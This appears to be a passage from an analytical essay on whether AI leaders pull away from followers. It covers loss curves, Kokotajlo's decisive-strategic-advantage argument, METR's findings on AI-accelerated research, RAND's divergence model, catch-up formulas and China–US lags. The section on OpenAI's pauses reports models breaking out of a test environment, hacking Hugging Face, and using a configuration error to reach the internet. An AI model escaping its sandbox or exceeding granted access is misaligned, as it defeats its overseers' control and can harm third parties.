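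The flat stretch in the OpenAI data may partly reflect how progress was measured. GPT-4o used a different tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and thezvi notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Larger tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress. Thezvi also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, which thezvi thinks is possible but unlikely.

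gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a more ordinary explanation for the sudden drop. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud, and then used two years of accumulated research and spare compute in quick succession. In that case the long-run average is a better guide than the recent slope. An unreleased OpenAI model from November reached 0.732, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). From GPT-4 to that model, the loss fell by about 0.05 a year. This is under a third of the recent rate, but about twice the rate from 2022 to 2025. Even on gw's reading, pretraining has not run out of room.

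A curve that Kaplan published in December shows that Anthropic's loss has also been falling. The two companies' figures are not comparable, because each tests on its own code. Neither chart can show whether returns to compute are diminishing, because both plot loss against time. Raschka wished for the same chart plotted against training compute, which would come closer to testing the law.

One disclosure suggests that better methods drove much of the progress at the frontier. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). This matters for followers because the meek-models calculation assumes that every developer automatically gets the 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithms. If the leader kept its methods secret and the meek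 developer gained only from cheaper chips, the same formulas would put the peak of the leader's advantage at 5.8 years instead of 3.3, and the gap in loss at that point would be 0.55 instead of 0.20.

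## The view that leaders pull away

A lead in AI may also grow because whoever has the best methods can use them to find the next ones sooner. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that this could happen even if AI progressed gradually. People who expected gradual progress usually thought that many projects would share in it, as several countries shared in the Industrial Revolution, and that none would get far ahead. Kokotajlo accepted their premise that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world, which writers on AI call a decisive strategic advantage.

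The argument starts from military history, where iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo thought that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier, so a 30-year lead would have been decisive. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be just as decisive, and leads of about a year are common between technology projects.

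Kokotajlo argued that a project could keep such a lead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined. In his toy model, each project can use its own secret innovations and everything that anyone has published. The project with the most secrets leads, and its lead grows if it also produces secrets fastest. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, since people and institutions would stay much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. England tried and failed to keep its industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy leaks far more than one company does.

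### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. The review compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars that enter a motorway on-ramp three seconds apart. Like Coefficient Giving's cyclists, the cars stay the same time apart while the distance between them grows. Public ideas are like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas are public, the wind provides 90 percent of the acceleration. The distance then grows slightly, while the lead in time shrinks sharply.

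Suppose a follower relies on 90 public ideas a year, and the leader has those plus 10 secret ideas of its own. A stock of 270 secret ideas puts the leader three years ahead. If all research speeds up tenfold, the follower gains 900 ideas a year and could make up 270 ideas in under four months. The leader would then need 2,700 secret ideas to stay three years ahead. It would add only 100 a year, so collecting the other 2,430 would take about 24 years.

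In the review, Kokotajlo conceded that the "original argument was wrong", but he did not rule out a decisive lead. He thought a company could probably gain such a lead if it did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also agreed with a commenter that a decisive lead is more likely than in past accelerations because leaks move slowly, though he was unsure whether this would outweigh the effect of public ideas. The chance of a decisive lead therefore depends heavily on how much of its progress the leader makes by itself.

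### AI that does AI research

AI systems that do research could greatly increase that share. They work inside the company that built them, and the company doesn't have to publish what they find. If AI raised the leader's own discoveries in the example from 10 a year to 100 while public ideas stayed at 90, each year of research would add more than a year to the follower's catch-up time.

There is now some evidence of how much AI speeds up a leading company. From August to October 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's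 version of the capability index, progress was 1.9 times as fast (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

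Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Kokotajlo predicted in 2019 that leading companies would "go quiet" in this way.

Secrecy also affects how large the lead appears. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Data from unreleased models make that reading much less plausible. A lag measured from public releases can therefore understate the leader's real advantage.

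OpenAI has reported progress in the same direction. When staff delegate research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents now complete 46 percent of them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the agents' performance as still uneven. The figures from both companies cover only leaders, so they don't show whether followers are getting a similar boost from their own models.

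In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to make up the difference. Improving algorithms takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't change, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast.

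Cotra raised the estimate to about tenfold, because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. Their report is only weak support for Cotra's estimate, because METR (2026) warned in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff had problems with its sample size and framing, and that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

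### When better AI stops producing better research

The loop continues only while each improvement in AI adds enough to research to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Cotra points out that the boost from AI must keep growing just to hold progress at its doubled pace, because the human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate.

The research equation of Whitfill and colleagues can show this. Suppose AI's contribution to research rises with A to the power k, where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and stands in for how good the AI is. With compute for experiments held constant, the yearly percentage improvement is

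(1/A) dA/dt ∝ A^(k−β)

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If k is larger than β, the leader improves its algorithms by a larger percentage each year than the follower does, so the ratio between them grows; if k is smaller, the ratio shrinks. A leader could pull away for several years and then lose some of its lead if k fell, perhaps because its models neared a ceiling or because it had far more ideas than it could test.

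Even a strong loop doesn't lengthen the lag in months if the follower later gets the same boost, as in the time-shift model. For the lag to grow, the leader must pass through each stage faster than the follower later does. This might happen because the leader has more compute to run AI researchers and test their ideas, or because it now keeps secret the kinds of methods the follower used to copy.

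### Three gaps in RAND's model

A lead could also grow without AI that improves itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two competing economies after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any work people can). The model tracks a technology gap (how good each side's AI is), a deployment gap (how widely each economy uses it) and a hardware gap (how much equipment each has to run it on).

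Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. Zero means parity, 0.69 a twofold advantage and 1.39 a fourfold one. The technology gap, Δx, changes at the rate

d(Δx)/dt = φ + λₓ Δx + β Δz

The first term, φ, is a temporary head start. The last is learning by doing, in which wider use of AI produces data and experience that improve it. Δz is the deployment gap, limited to what the hardware can support, and β is the strength of the learning effect. (It is unrelated to the β in the research equation.)

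The feedback parameter λₓ determines how the technology gap changes when nothing else affects it. When λₓ is negative, knowledge spreads to the follower and the gap closes. At −0.14, the logarithmic gap halves about every five years. When λₓ is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up. At 0.1, the logarithmic gap doubles about every seven years, so a twofold advantage becomes fourfold after about seven years and sixteenfold after about fourteen.

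The gaps in deployment and hardware complete the loops. Better technology encourages wider deployment (with strength ρ), but a shortage of hardware limits it (τ). The leader's extra income pays for more hardware (μ). Deployment and hardware advantages also fade, at rates λ_z and λ_h, as the follower adopts AI and builds data centres. Sytsma says the leader has a decisive economic advantage when the reinforcing loops are stronger than these equalising forces.

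### Four archetypes

Sytsma illustrates the model with four sets of assumptions. All four give the leader a six-month head start in all three gaps, which by itself puts the leader's technology about 28 percent ahead.

| Archetype | λₓ | λ_z and λ_h | β | ρ | τ | μ | Outcome over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | Return to parity |
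| Stable gap | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 | Lasting but limited gap |
| Intelligence explosion | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | Rapid divergence |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Comparable divergence in income |

Of the four cases, the scaling wall is the closest to a plateau, and the follower catches up. The technology gap halves every 2.8 years if nothing adds to it, and the feedback loops that could do so are very weak. A 28 percent lead would shrink to about 3 percent in a little over eight years. The model produces this convergence by assuming that advantages near a wall fade quickly and bring little further benefit, rather than deriving it from the leader's levelling off.

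In the stable-gap case, scarce hardware keeps the gap from growing. When hardware is plentiful, the gaps diverge if βρ exceeds λₓλ_z. Here βρ is 0.08 and λₓλ_z is 0.0225, so the gaps would diverge if the leader could deploy as much AI as it wanted. When hardware is the limit and capital adjusts quickly, the same parameters give a gap whose slowest-fading part halves about every 32 years. The gap therefore lasts through the 20-year simulation, although it would eventually close.

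The intelligence explosion combines self-improving technology with AI workers ten times as productive as people. In the development flywheel, technology does not improve itself, AI is about as productive as a person, and technology spreads quickly to the follower. The leader still pulls away because deployment and technology strongly reinforce each other. β times ρ is 0.81, while λₓ times λ_z is only 0.04. When hardware runs short, the leader's income pays for more, and the gap continues to grow.

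A follower could therefore match the leader's best model and still fall further behind in income. A blog summary of the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, makes this point about DeepSeek, whose efficient R1 model appeared to match American models in January 2025. Efficiency gains may close a capability gap without closing the gaps in deployment or infrastructure. The summary adds that China's ability to deploy technology and build infrastructure at scale could give it an advantage even without the best models.

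### The simulations

Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations, each with parameters drawn independently at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Investment either responded quickly to higher productivity or built up slowly through saving. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome after 20 years, first for fast and then for slow investment.

| Head start | Stable: gaps tend to close | Diverging, income gap under 100-fold | Income gap reached 100-fold |
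|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20 / 24 | 34 / 38 | 46 / 39 |
| 6 months | 20 / 22 | 27 / 33 | 53 / 45 |
| 12 months | 21 / 20 | 23 / 34 | 57 / 46 |
| 24 months | 22 / 20 | 16 / 21 | 62 / 58 |

About a fifth of the runs were stable no matter how long the head start was. A longer head start made diverging runs more extreme but hardly changed how many diverged. The middle group's label makes it sound more dramatic than it was. After 20 years, the leader's income in that group was on average only about 30 percent higher.

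Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold income gap, 1,942 had self-improving AI (a positive λₓ). The other 82 did so without it, 80 of them mainly because the leader reinvested its income in hardware. Only two relied on the development flywheel alone, because growing deployment usually runs into a hardware shortage. According to the blog summary, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-improving AI and about 14.5 years without it.

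Sytsma also tested whether the follower could still prevent this outcome by acting once the leader's income was five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's technology, hardware and reinvestment together. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely the leader can deploy its AI, for example through standards and purchasing rules in other countries. The table shows the percentage of 100-fold outcomes that weak, medium and strong versions of each policy prevented.

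| Policy | With self-improving AI | Without self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 3 / 6 / 12 | 30 / 68 / 93 |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.3 / 0.6 / 0.8 | 10 / 15 / 19 |

Even strong denial usually fails against self-improving AI at this stage, and when it fails, it delays the 100-fold gap by only 1.3 years on average. Strong denial that begins earlier works about a quarter of the time. One reason these figures are low is that the strong policy lowers λₓ by only 0.06, while λₓ can be as high as 0.5 in the simulations, so the technology gap keeps reinforcing itself in most runs.

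Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully. The results support this less clearly when AI does not improve itself. In those runs, moving from weak to strong denial at the same late date raises the success rate from 30 to 93 percent, and strong denial works almost equally well across a range of early starting points. But a follower may have no means of denial. Today, the leading country restricts the follower's access to advanced chips.

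### How much depends on the assumptions

The percentages are shares of the parameter combinations that Sytsma chose to test, not probabilities. The report describes several of the ranges as speculative. For example, β and ρ each range from 0 to 1 because no data exist on how strong these effects would be.

The range for λₓ matters most. It runs from −0.30 to 0.50 with every value equally likely, so about five in eight draws are positive, and in this model a positive λₓ always leads to divergence. About 2,500 runs should therefore have had self-improving AI. More than three quarters of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only about one in 18 of the others. A different range for this parameter would greatly change the headline results.

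Sytsma calculated the upper limit of 0.5 by assuming that software efficiency doubles every six months and that automated research makes this progress four times as fast. Sytsma also counted half of the software progress as relevant to the technology gap and assumed that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. Using Cotra's two- to threefold software speed-up in the same formula gives 0.18 to 0.35, which is still positive. But no one has measured the share of the speed-up that stays with the leader, which is the part that matters most to a follower.

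The formula also contains a mismatch, since it yields a fixed amount to add to the logarithmic gap each year, whereas λₓ multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. For a smaller lead, λₓ gives less divergence than the calculation supports, and for a larger lead it gives more.

The model also assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human labour, so a shortage of people never limits output. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible. But as long as people remain important to production, additional AI raises output less, which weakens the loops that depend on deployment. The model leaves out alliances and most trade, and it measures income gaps between economies, which may differ from capability gaps between AI developers.

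The model's most important simplification for studying a plateau is that its feedback parameters never change. A simulated leader has self-improving AI for the full 20 years or not at all, whereas a real one might pull far ahead and then hit a scaling wall. If λₓ switched from positive to the scaling-wall value of −0.25 when the leader's technology was 100 times as good, and nothing else added to the gap, the advantage would fall to tenfold in 2.8 years and to less than twofold in a little over eight. The leader's larger stock of hardware and wider deployment would slow that decline if they still helped it improve its technology.

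## How long it takes to catch a leader that stops

When the leader stops, a follower that makes its own discoveries can carry on at the same pace, but one that mostly copies slows down as it gets closer. Economists have modelled copying since the 1960s, mainly to explain how farms, firms and countries adopt existing technology.

### Closing a share of the gap

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, started from the observation that better-educated American farmers adopted new techniques sooner. Their simplest model is the time-shift model, with a lag that is shorter where people are better educated. They found this unsatisfactory because the delay should also depend on how profitable the new techniques are. So they proposed another model, in which the speed of adoption depends on the gap:

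dA/dt = c (T − A)

T is the best technology known, A is the technology in use, and c is the share of the gap between them that adopters close each year. When T grows at a steady rate λ, A eventually grows at the same rate and stays at a fraction c/(c + λ) of T. If A grew faster, the gap would narrow, which would slow A's growth.

With c at 0.2 and T growing 5 percent a year, A settles at 80 percent of T, about four and a half years behind. If T grows 10 percent a year instead, A settles at 67 percent of T, about four years behind. Faster progress at the frontier therefore widens the proportional gap but slightly shortens the lag.

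If T stops growing, the gap halves every three and a half years but never fully closes. The follower that was four and a half years behind would reach 92 percent of the frontier four and a half years after the stop, and 99 percent after 15 years. In the time-shift model, it would fully catch up in four and a half years.

### Followers that are too far behind

In this equation, a follower's percentage growth has no upper limit, so a country with a hundredth of the leader's technology should grow extraordinarily fast. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared it with a version in which distance makes copying harder. They also let each country make discoveries of its own at rate g:

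Exponential: (1/A) dA/dt = g + c (Aₘ/A − 1)

Logistic: (1/A) dA/dt = g + c (1 − A/Aₘ)

Aₘ is the leader's productivity, which grows at rate gₘ. Near the frontier, the two equations give almost the same growth. Far from the frontier, copying in the logistic version adds at most c to the follower's growth rate, so the follower cannot grow faster than g + c. The ratio of the follower's productivity to the leader's falls towards zero if the leader grows faster than that, and settles at (c + g − gₘ)/c if the leader grows more slowly. In the exponential version, the ratio always settles at a positive level, c/(c + gₘ − g), wherever the follower starts.

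When the leader stops (gₘ = 0), even a logistic follower that had been losing ground starts to catch up, though it may take a very long time. Suppose a follower has 1 percent of the leader's productivity, copies at a rate of 0.05 a year and discovers nothing itself. It reaches half the leader's level in 14 years under the exponential equation and in 92 years under the logistic one. It never fully catches up under either equation, but a follower that makes any discoveries of its own (g > 0) eventually overtakes the leader.

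Benhabib and Spiegel tested the equations on the productivity of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and the results favoured the logistic version. They estimated that a country's adults needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 for the country to match American productivity growth. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind. This is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because they estimated the threshold from the same 35 years of data. By 1995, only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were below the updated threshold.

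An AI company with too little compute or too few skilled researchers to reproduce the leader's methods could be in a similar position to a follower held back by a lack of schooling. A plateau in the leader's progress would help such a company even if it had no effect on the company's own resources.

### When copying becomes more expensive

Benhabib and Spiegel also restate a 1997 model by the economists Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin, in which copying costs more as the follower approaches the frontier. The leading country invents new products, and the following country pays to imitate them. The cost of imitating one product is

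v = η B^σ

B is the number of products the follower can make divided by the number the leader can make, and η and σ are positive constants. If the leader's range of products grows at rate γ, and the follower spends a constant amount P on imitation for each product it already makes, then

(1/B) dB/dt = P / (η B^σ) − γ

While the leader keeps inventing, B settles where B^σ = P/(ηγ). At that point imitation is so expensive that the follower can only just keep pace. A follower that is richer or imitates more cheaply settles closer to the leader.

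When the leader stops, γ drops to zero and the follower reaches the frontier in a finite time that is longer than its lag. A follower with half as many products as a leader whose range had been growing 10 percent a year has a lag of 6.9 years. Catching up takes 10 years if σ is 1, and 15 years if σ is 2, because costs then rise more steeply. Once it catches up, the follower has nothing left to imitate, and in this model it has no other way to progress.

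### Gan's formula

Gan combines copying in the style of Nelson and Phelps with research that the follower does itself. If a is the speed of the follower's own research, G the capability gap and δ the share of the gap that copying closes each month, the follower's speed is a + δG. Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G₀. The gap then shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −a − δG

The solution is

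G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) e^(−δt) − a/δ

This reaches zero when e^(δt) equals 1 + δG₀/a, so

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ

Before the halt, the follower was keeping pace with the leader, so both were moving at a + δG₀ and the lag was G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag, and writing u for δG₀/a, gives

catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

Here u is the amount the follower copied for each unit of progress it made itself, so u/(1 + u) is the copied share of its progress. A follower that copied nothing takes as long as its lag to catch up. One that copied half its progress takes 1.4 times its lag, and one that copied 99 percent takes 4.7 times its lag.

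A six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time give a ratio of 2, which requires u to be about 3.92. The copied share is then 3.92/4.92, or 80 percent. (The 81 percent in Gan's main results comes from a fuller version of the model, in which research speeds up over time.)

Catching up takes an extra six months because the follower slows down as it has less left to copy. Suppose both developers were advancing one unit a month, six units apart, and the follower made 0.2 units of its monthly progress itself and copied the other 0.8. In the first six months after the leader stops, the follower covers 4.1 units. The remaining 1.9 take another six months, as its speed falls to the 0.2 units a month it makes itself.

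### Where the twelve months come from

Gan took both the lag and the catch-up time from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post by the AI Futures Project with proposals for slowing American AI development. The post puts the American lead over China at "about 4-8 months" and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead, according to the post, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America. The post gives no data or calculation for either number.

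The 80 percent copied share depends heavily on these two judgements. With the catch-up time fixed at 12 months, a four-month lag implies that the follower copied 94 percent of its progress, and an eight-month lag implies 58 percent. The AI Futures Project used the estimate to argue that the United States had room to slow down for a while. A shorter catch-up time would weaken that argument.

Gan also assumes that the follower's own research stays the same when there is less to copy. A real developer could move its staff and computers from imitation to research. Benhabib and Spiegel discuss this choice in a version of the exponential model where a country divides its skilled workers between imitation and innovation. In that version, the best policy is to put all of them on imitation until the gap falls below a threshold, then switch them all to innovation. A follower that did this would slow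 down less near the end, so it would catch up sooner than Gan's formula implies.

### A leader that slows down without stopping

If the leader keeps moving at speed ν, the gap changes at the rate ν − a − δG. It heads towards a resting level of

G* = (ν − a) / δ

The sign of G* determines who ends up ahead. If the leader progresses at least as fast as the follower's own research, the gap never closes, because a follower cannot pass the leader by copying it. If the leader progresses more slowly, the follower overtakes it unless development ends first.

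The table applies this rule to the example above, where the follower's own research adds 0.2 units a month and the leader changes speed from one unit a month to the speed shown.

| Leader's new speed (units a month) | Long-run gap (units) | Long-run lag | Long-run catch-up time if the leader then stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5 | 6.8 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 6 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.5 months | 6.8 months |
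| 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.4 months | 1.6 months |
| 0.1 | follower overtakes after 16 months | none | none |

In this model, a leader that halves its speed keeps its lead indefinitely and slows the follower to half speed as well. But if it later stops, it loses its lead in under seven months instead of 12. Doubling the leader's speed (first row) hardly changes the lag but adds five months to the catch-up time, because the follower relies on copying for even more of its progress.

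In Gan's full model, compute grows and better AI speeds up research. At the same capability and date, the follower's own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's full speed. The leader could stay ahead with very little compute, because cutting research compute to a quarter only halves the speed of research. It normally uses half its compute to improve capability, but about 0.86 percent of its total compute would be enough. If the leader used only 0.5 percent, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

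### Why the catch-up time falls during a shared pause

In Gan's full model, a follower that broke a shared pause agreement while the leader remained stopped would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two.

The shorter times come entirely from the follower's own research getting faster. In the model, compute doubles every six months and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so the follower's own research would be twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. The amount left to copy stays the same. Replacing a with 2a and 4a in the simple formula gives 8.2 and 5.1 months, close to the results of the full model.

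The effect is larger for followers that copy less. Gan also calculated catch-up times for followers that have the same six-month lag but do different amounts of their own research. In the first four rows of the table, the follower is just keeping pace with the leader when the pause begins.

| Copied share of progress | Own research relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | After one year | After two years |
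|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 0%, with the leader's compute | 1.00 | 4.4 months | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The last row is shorter than the lag itself. For a follower that copies nothing, the catch-up time at the start of the pause is

T = ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) / κ] / γ

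L is the lag, κ is the follower's research capacity divided by the leader's, and γ is the growth rate of research capacity, which is ln 2/12 a month. With a six-month lag and half the leader's compute, κ is 0.71 and the catch-up time T is exactly six months, because the leader had that much compute six months earlier. With all of the leader's present compute, κ is 1 and T is 4.4 months, because the follower does the same research with more compute than the leader had at that stage.

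The table also casts doubt on the 12-month figure. In Gan's model, a follower needs only 1.7 percent of the leader's compute to do its own research at 13 percent of the leader's speed. *Why America Wins* estimated that China had about a fifth as many advanced chips as the United States. A fifth of the compute would give 45 percent of the speed, slightly more than in the third row, where the catch-up time is 7.6 months. A tenth would give 32 percent, which falls between the second and third rows. So either Chinese developers get much less research out of their chips than American ones do, or they copy less and would catch up sooner than the AI Futures Project expects. National chip totals are only a rough guide, because they include chips that AI developers don't use for research.

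A follower can also overtake a stopped leader and later lose the lead. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower breaks a three-year pause on the first day and passes the leader's frozen level after 12 months. The leader waits out the full three years, yet less than four months after restarting, it becomes the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Once the follower is in front, it has nobody to copy, and its own research is too slow to reach that point in the remaining two years.

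### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has paused some of its most advanced work twice in 2026, and both pauses were much shorter than any of these catch-up times. In August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had stopped some training after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Smaller training runs continued, but the largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold after the two weeks.

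The next pause covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models and, by the company's account, lasted from September 20 to October 1. It came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

An eleven-day pause would matter little even if every company at the frontier had stopped. In the simple version of Gan's model, a follower six months behind would close about 6 percent of the gap, and its catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 11.6. Once the leader returned to full speed, the follower would have less to copy because it was closer, and the gap would widen again, regaining half of what it had lost in about five months. In reality only one company paused, so followers could still learn from its competitors.

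### Three forecasts from one six-month lag

A time-shift model and a diffusion model can both describe a follower that stays six months behind a steadily advancing leader, but they give different forecasts once the leader stops. The table shows how much of the original gap would remain if the follower repeated the leader's path at the leader's old speed, if 80 percent of the follower's progress had come from copying, or if all of it had.

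| Months after the leader stops | Time-shift model | 80% copied | All copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |
| 3 | 50% | 59% | 61% |
| 6 | none | 31% | 37% |
| 12 | none | none | 14% |
| 24 | none | none | 2% |

In the last column, the follower never fully catches up, although after two years the difference might be too small to notice. In the middle column, it catches up after 12 months and then moves ahead at its own slow pace. In the time-shift model, it catches up after six months and stops at the leader's level.

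The forecasts are nearly identical at first because the follower starts at the same speed in all three. After eleven days they differ by about 0.2 percentage points, so a pause as short as OpenAI's could not show which one is right. The leader would have to pause for several months before the difference became clear.

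## How far behind followers have been since 2023

No leader has stopped for long enough to show which of those forecasts is right, so the evidence about followers comes from years when the frontier kept advancing. Over that time, estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones have ranged from about one month to 14 months. The estimates vary partly because the gap itself changed, and partly because they use different tests and different rules for converting scores into months.

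### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is fitted

Several of the estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adapts a method from school testing called item response theory. A student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. The index treats AI models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

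C is the model's capability, and D and s are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a slightly better model scores much higher.

Fitting one formula to all the scores makes models comparable even if they took different tests, and it accounts for easy tests on which every strong model scores near 100 percent. scaling01 gives an example from Anthropic's version of the index, where GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, has a difficulty just under 130. Given Claude 3 Opus's capability, the formula predicts a score slightly below 50 percent, and the model scored 50.4 percent.

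The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores also shift as new results come in. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, had 144.6 points in Epoch AI's data from that month and 146.5 in the data from May 2026.

### China against the United States

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to December 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. For each day, it took the best Chinese model and looked for the last date on which the leading American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. The longest lag came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. Every model at the frontier in those three years was American.

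Because new models arrive in steps, a small difference in score can change the measured lag by months. At the end of the data, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 2.2 points below o3 on the original scores but only 0.8 points below on the revised ones, a gap small enough to count as a tie under the one-point rule. If the two are tied, the lag is measured from the next clear advance, GPT-5 in August 2025, so a revision of less than two points could shorten it by almost four months.

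### Open-weight models against closed ones

Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. Open models trailed by three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025, while Chinese models trailed by seven. The two groups are largely the same, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the open group also includes American models such as Meta's Llama series, which may explain some of the difference.

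The rule for a tie may explain more of it. In the 2026 study that found a four-month lag, Epoch AI repeated the fit many times on randomly resampled test scores. It counted an open model as level with an older frontier model if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the repetitions. This test is lenient because the scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, one of the best open models of April 2026, had an estimated score of 151.6, with an interval from 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 in November 2025, so on the central estimates Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it was released.

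The lag grew from three months to four, a small increase compared with the two months that a stricter rule adds. The average gap of 8 points is also uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from 7 to 11.

### Kimi K3 on two indexes

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 of them. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic tasks, and none was a serious test of mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI ran separately, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

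Using early results from Epoch AI and Moonshot, scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's capability score at 155.5, with a 90 percent interval from 154 to 158. This estimate is between the scores of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro and implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. But Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. That index is an average of test results, weighted as the firm chooses, and coding and agent tasks then made up 58 percent of it.

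Trendlines through each country's best models give longer lags (6.1 months on the Epoch index and 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index) because they smooth out a single strong release. If these trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the Epoch index.

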